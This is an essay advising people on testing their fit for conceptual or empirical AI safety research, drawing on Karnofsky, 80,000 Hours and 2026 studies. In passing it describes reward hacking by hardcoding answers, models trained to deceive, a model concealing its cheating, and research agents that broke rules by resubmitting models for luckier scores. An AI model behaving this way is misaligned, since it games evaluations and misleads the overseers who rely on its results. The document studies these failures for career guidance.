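Testing stamina is still defensible. With fewer than 20 people in the field, most newcomers could not expect a mentor. In an informal note for colleagues, which he warns is not carefully expressed, Karnofsky says that serious impact nearly always comes from someone who is obsessed with a task and has spent a lot of time on it, almost always more than about 1,000 hours, even in a new area. A person who cannot bear 60 hours is unlikely to reach 1,000. But he also says that impact takes ability and adaptiveness, which the early stages hardly measure.

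After the free day, the reader could check the quality of their work with little extra effort by sending a page to one or two experienced people and asking whether it contains anything worth pursuing. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post made a related case for publishing short pieces that others can criticise before attempting a long report. Muehlhauser replied that separate authors almost never succeed in building on one another's small papers. He may be right about how to produce good research, but someone testing their fit mostly needs to find out whether their ideas are any good, and they would learn that sooner from short pieces.

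### Whether it works

Karnofsky gives no figures for how many people passed each stage, or how many of them went on to do good research. The closest thing to outcome data is a comment from Caleb Parikh, who was considering grants for people who wanted to try the questions. Parikh had met few people who had put in substantial effort, but had seen many who supported others trying. Most people may have stopped early, as Karnofsky predicted, or few may have started.

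At least one reader took up part of the question about which alignment research is both useful and easy to join, applied it to interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and published two posts within three months. They did not say whether they had followed the stages. Another reader wrote in a LessWrong review that *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* had given them more confidence to continue full-time alignment research, which is better evidence of morale than of fit. By 2023 Karnofsky was reluctant to recommend such work as a main career option.

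People who are not ready to choose a question can start with *Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)*, which another author loosely based on the 2021 post and ran at a conference for students and people early in their careers. It takes 45 to 60 minutes. Participants list important problems and the skills that would solve them, imagine a more skilled version of themselves in five years, and write down what they are good at now. Finally, they choose skills to develop and look for low-effort ways to test them over the next few weeks.

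Nobody can fail the exercise, and noticing an assumption about one's career counts as success. It measures only what participants believe about themselves, and they are encouraged not to be humble. It is useful for deciding which aptitude to test, but someone who comes away convinced they would be an excellent researcher still has to find out how they actually spend a free day. Participants are also asked to name people they could realistically approach for advice, and anyone starting Karnofsky's test would benefit from having those names ready before the sixth stage.

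## Using the distinction to choose AI safety work

### Two meanings of "empirical"

People in AI safety would usually call Ines's argument conceptual research, and they would call her second experiment empirical research if an engineer ran it on a language model. In Karnofsky's 2021 post, however, the engineer's aptitude would be software engineering, or academia if the engineer worked at a university. He noted that some engineers at AI companies work directly on alignment, while others build the large systems that alignment researchers study. He reserved the research aptitude for questions such as when transformative AI will arrive and how large the risks are, and its empirical side was mostly quantitative social science.

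One extension of Karnofsky's framework is to advise people who like arguments to do conceptual alignment research and people who like data to run experiments on models. Anyone who follows this advice needs to know which signs of progress to use, because Karnofsky gives different ones for each aptitude.

| Work | Aptitude in the 2021 post | Signs that it is going well |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating when transformative AI will arrive | Conceptual and empirical research | New points that several respected people accept, after about a year of full-time work |
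| Running experiments on models at a company | Software engineering | Promotions, good performance reviews and glowing references from impressive colleagues |
| Running experiments on models at a university | Academia | Fast advancement by the standards of the field |

An engineer who mistakenly used the research milestones could spend a year running good experiments for a team and conclude that they were failing, because they had made no new points about AI risk. The opposite mistake is probably worse, because a philosopher learns little from excellent teaching references about whether they can choose a question and work on it alone.

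### Work with a manager

In February 2023 Karnofsky published a list of jobs that could help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He thought research and engineering on AI safety required a lot of talent but not necessarily a background in AI. He put open-ended thinking, including work on his 2022 questions, in a separate group of jobs that came with little guidance and made sense only for readers who saw the description and instantly thought "That's me".

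He also wanted more people to work on threat assessment, which means finding out how dangerous AI systems might become. Just as medical researchers give mice cancer to test treatments, AI researchers could train a model to deceive people, then study which kinds of training produce deception and whether existing safety techniques remove it. Researchers call these models "model organisms". Although this work consists of experiments, its purpose is to estimate the size of a risk, which the 2021 post treated as part of the research aptitude. Someone still has to argue about what a result would show, as Ines did.

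Karnofsky's *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, from January 2024, lists jobs with relatively clear goals, at established organisations, for people who know little about AI. Many were for software engineers who would build or run tests of AI models' dangerous capabilities, such as explaining how to make a bioweapon. He chose most of the employers by looking for AI-focused organisations with at least ten openings on the 80,000 Hours job board. This method was sensible but bound to favour engineering, because few organisations will ever advertise ten openings for people to think about vague questions.

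Karnofsky was working at the AI company Anthropic by July 2025, when he recorded the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. In it, he recalled that around 2016, alignment researchers had no AI systems capable enough to be interesting, so almost all their work was conceptual. Open Philanthropy funded that work, but he did not expect much from it. Now, he said, people can join an organisation, try what their manager asks, and find out whether it worked.

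Karnofsky's example was reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program that should calculate them. One remedy is to tell the model during training that such shortcuts are fine, then tell it the opposite once people are using it. This should make the model less likely to learn to take shortcuts when told not to. He said this apparently works somewhat, and that researchers can observe whether a model cheats less. He also told listeners that they no longer had to be "a conceptual self-starter, theorist mathematician, or a policy person".

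Karnofsky had reasons to hold this view. His wife is Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, and he said he was describing only the work he happened to know about. He enjoys philosophy, and it often changes how he thinks, but he generally doesn't believe philosophers' conclusions because he thinks the discipline has a poor track record.

A harder problem for his argument is that researchers can learn whether they have changed a model's behaviour without learning whether they have made anyone safer. Karnofsky granted that a model might only get better at hiding its reward hacking, although he thought current models were flaky enough for researchers to put some bounds on this. In the same interview, he gave one person's work on AI a barely better than 50% chance of doing more good than harm. Even after five years of quick feedback on every task, an engineer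 could be almost as unsure as a philosopher whether their work had done more good than harm.

Some of the projects he recommends still involve conceptual questions. One is improving the document that sets out how a model should behave. Its writers have to decide when the model should follow a user over the business that deployed it, and when, if ever, it should try to foil a human plot. No experiment can settle these questions, but people can now work on them in an ordinary job. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes taking such a job. He had led the team at Open Philanthropy that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities, including how soon powerful AI would arrive and how bad it might be. He left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. His career shows that the research aptitude Karnofsky described in 2021 can lead to a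 job at an AI company, though few newcomers will have his seven years of experience in such work.

There is also a case for doing conceptual work before any experiment. If *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is right about systems smarter than their overseers, some people should already be working out what it would take to oversee such systems.

### Signs of fit

80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* places most of the field on a spectrum from empirical research (experiments on current systems) to theoretical research (conceptual and mathematical work on making future systems safe). It also distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who mainly carry out the projects.

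| Role | Main work | Rough sign of fit |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical contributor | Programming and running experiments | Can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours |
| Theoretical contributor | Proving theorems and building formal frameworks | Could have entered a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science |
| Research lead | Choosing projects and managing a team | Has a doctorate, or could get one |

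The test for empirical contributors came from Google DeepMind's safety team. A hiring manager at Anthropic suggested another test, which is to add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, in a few weeks. These tests are more objective than Karnofsky's research milestones because a reproduced result either matches the original or doesn't. They also take longer than his first few stages. At the 15 focused hours a week he assumes for the four-week stage, 300 hours would take 20 weeks.

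The guide dates from when applicants wrote most of the code themselves. AI agents can now do much of the programming, so reproducing a paper is weaker evidence of skill than it was, unless the applicant can explain why earlier attempts failed.

The theoretical track is narrower than what Karnofsky meant by conceptual research. He listed philosophy first among the subjects to study, while 80,000 Hours says people generally need a quantitative background and that even the more conceptual approaches rely heavily on formal frameworks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was one of the few places hiring theoretical contributors in 2023. It did not require research experience, but looked for creativity, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, experience with tasks such as proving theorems, and evidence that the applicant had thought a lot about alignment. A philosopher who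 cannot do mathematics would meet perhaps half of these criteria.

For many people, the choice between leading and contributing may matter more than the choice between theory and experiment. Leaders of empirical projects do less programming than contributors and depend more on theoretical understanding and research taste, the ability to tell which projects are worth doing. So someone who enjoys experiments but wants to lead will eventually need some of a conceptual researcher's skills.

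Most leads have doctorates, which take years. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, the 80,000 Hours co-founder considers scenarios ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and recommends weighing the urgency of the risks against one's career stage. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2027 would finish in 2032, three years after human-level AI arrives in the fastest scenario. A contributor role can teach someone about their fit within months, which is a reason to look for one first.

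### What AI agents can already do

Karnofsky described reward hacking as a problem where people can try something and see whether it works. Thirteen months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this kind of trial and error on ten failures, including reward hacking, deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour and shared the results.

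Their score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that rose from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on the third scored zero, rather than the 33% an ordinary average would give. They also kept one test hidden from the agents, and on all ten failures the agents' top method beat the untrained model on that test.

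The researchers then paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. They worked on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after the agents had run for an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour per agent, a team of five cost roughly $130 for that time, excluding hardware, while one human idea could cost $1,200.

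The comparison favored the agents because they could learn from each result, while the people submitted one idea and never saw it run. There were also about four human ideas per failure, compared with roughly 150 scored methods from the agents, and the best of 150 noisy scores will be partly luck. But when the researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea, those runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents' advantages explain this result less easily, and it suggests that a newcomer should not plan a career around raising scores on existing safety tests.

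People still decided which failures to study, chose and checked the tests, and wrote the rules. These decisions mattered because methods that the agents developed against only one test did not generalise. The agents also broke the rules in 2.4% of attempts, for example by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that researchers can already measure, and point out that an automated researcher is more dangerous where flawed human judgement would let its mistakes through. Much conceptual work carries this danger. For example, an AI system may write a persuasive argument about how a future model will behave, and readers may have no reliable way to check it.

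Research taste is hard to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the preference of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for people. The margin of error was about ten points either way, so the model's score was barely distinguishable from guessing. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it seems to have got only about four of the other 18 right. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

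The human figure also calls for caution. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only about 53% of the time. Agreement reached 77% after Baig and colleagues had them talk in pairs, kept only strong preferences, and dropped pairs of proposals with similar scores. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

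The models' low scores are only weak evidence that conceptual research will be hard to automate. The models chose between finished proposals for experiments, written by an AI model, which is a different task from finding a new argument. A model that does badly at this task could still produce an important argument that most researchers would at first dislike. The mathematical end of theoretical research may also be easier to automate than deciding which experiment to run, because people can check a proof even when they could not have found it.

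This complicates Karnofsky's 2025 advice. Quick, clear feedback helps a person learn whether they are good at something, but it also lets an AI agent try hundreds of methods overnight. Quick experiments are still a good first trial, but they are a less reliable guide to what a person should be doing in five years.

### An engineer and a philosopher

Suppose Pieter is a software engineer who likes to find out the same afternoon whether his fix worked. Among the aptitudes in the 2021 post, his is software engineering, so his first trial should be an experiment rather than an essay. He takes a small open model that often agrees with users' false statements and trains it to stop. Before he starts, he sets aside a second test, written in a different style from the main one. After a weekend, with an AI agent writing most of the code, the model's score has risen from 40% to 70% on the main test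 but only from 40% to 43% on the second.

His next step is more informative than either score. If he gets curious, discovers that the model has merely learned to contradict anyone who states an opinion, and designs a test that catches this, he is doing the part of the work that the agents in the 2026 study left to people. He should then apply for engineering jobs on safety teams. If he only wants to raise 70% to 80%, he is competing with agents that cost $4 an hour.

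He should reconsider if he cannot reproduce and explain a published result after about 300 hours, or if he gets a job and his best colleagues would not recommend him. He would still be an engineer and could try information security. If he keeps putting off the next experiment to write about what sycophancy really is, he should try a conceptual question.

Ruth teaches philosophy and has published 30 essays unprompted, so she has probably passed the milestone that Karnofsky expects to stop most people. She should begin with his staged test, ideally using a question that experimenters depend on. One such question is when a model can be said to believe something, because showing that a model is lying requires some answer to it. After her first free day, she sends a page to three people who run experiments on deception and asks whether they would now interpret any of their results differently.

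She should not give up after one discouraging reply, because experienced researchers agree with each other so little. Suppose a good page gets an encouraging reply 60% of the time and a poor page gets one 40% of the time. If she starts with a 50% chance that her page is good, one discouraging reply lowers that chance to 40%, and three independent ones lower it to 23%.

After a year of full-time work, she should have mostly reached Karnofsky's other milestones and persuaded at least some people who initially disagreed with her. If only people who already shared her view admire her work, and no experimenter has changed a test or an interpretation because of it, she should try another aptitude. Communication would be an obvious choice because she writes so easily.
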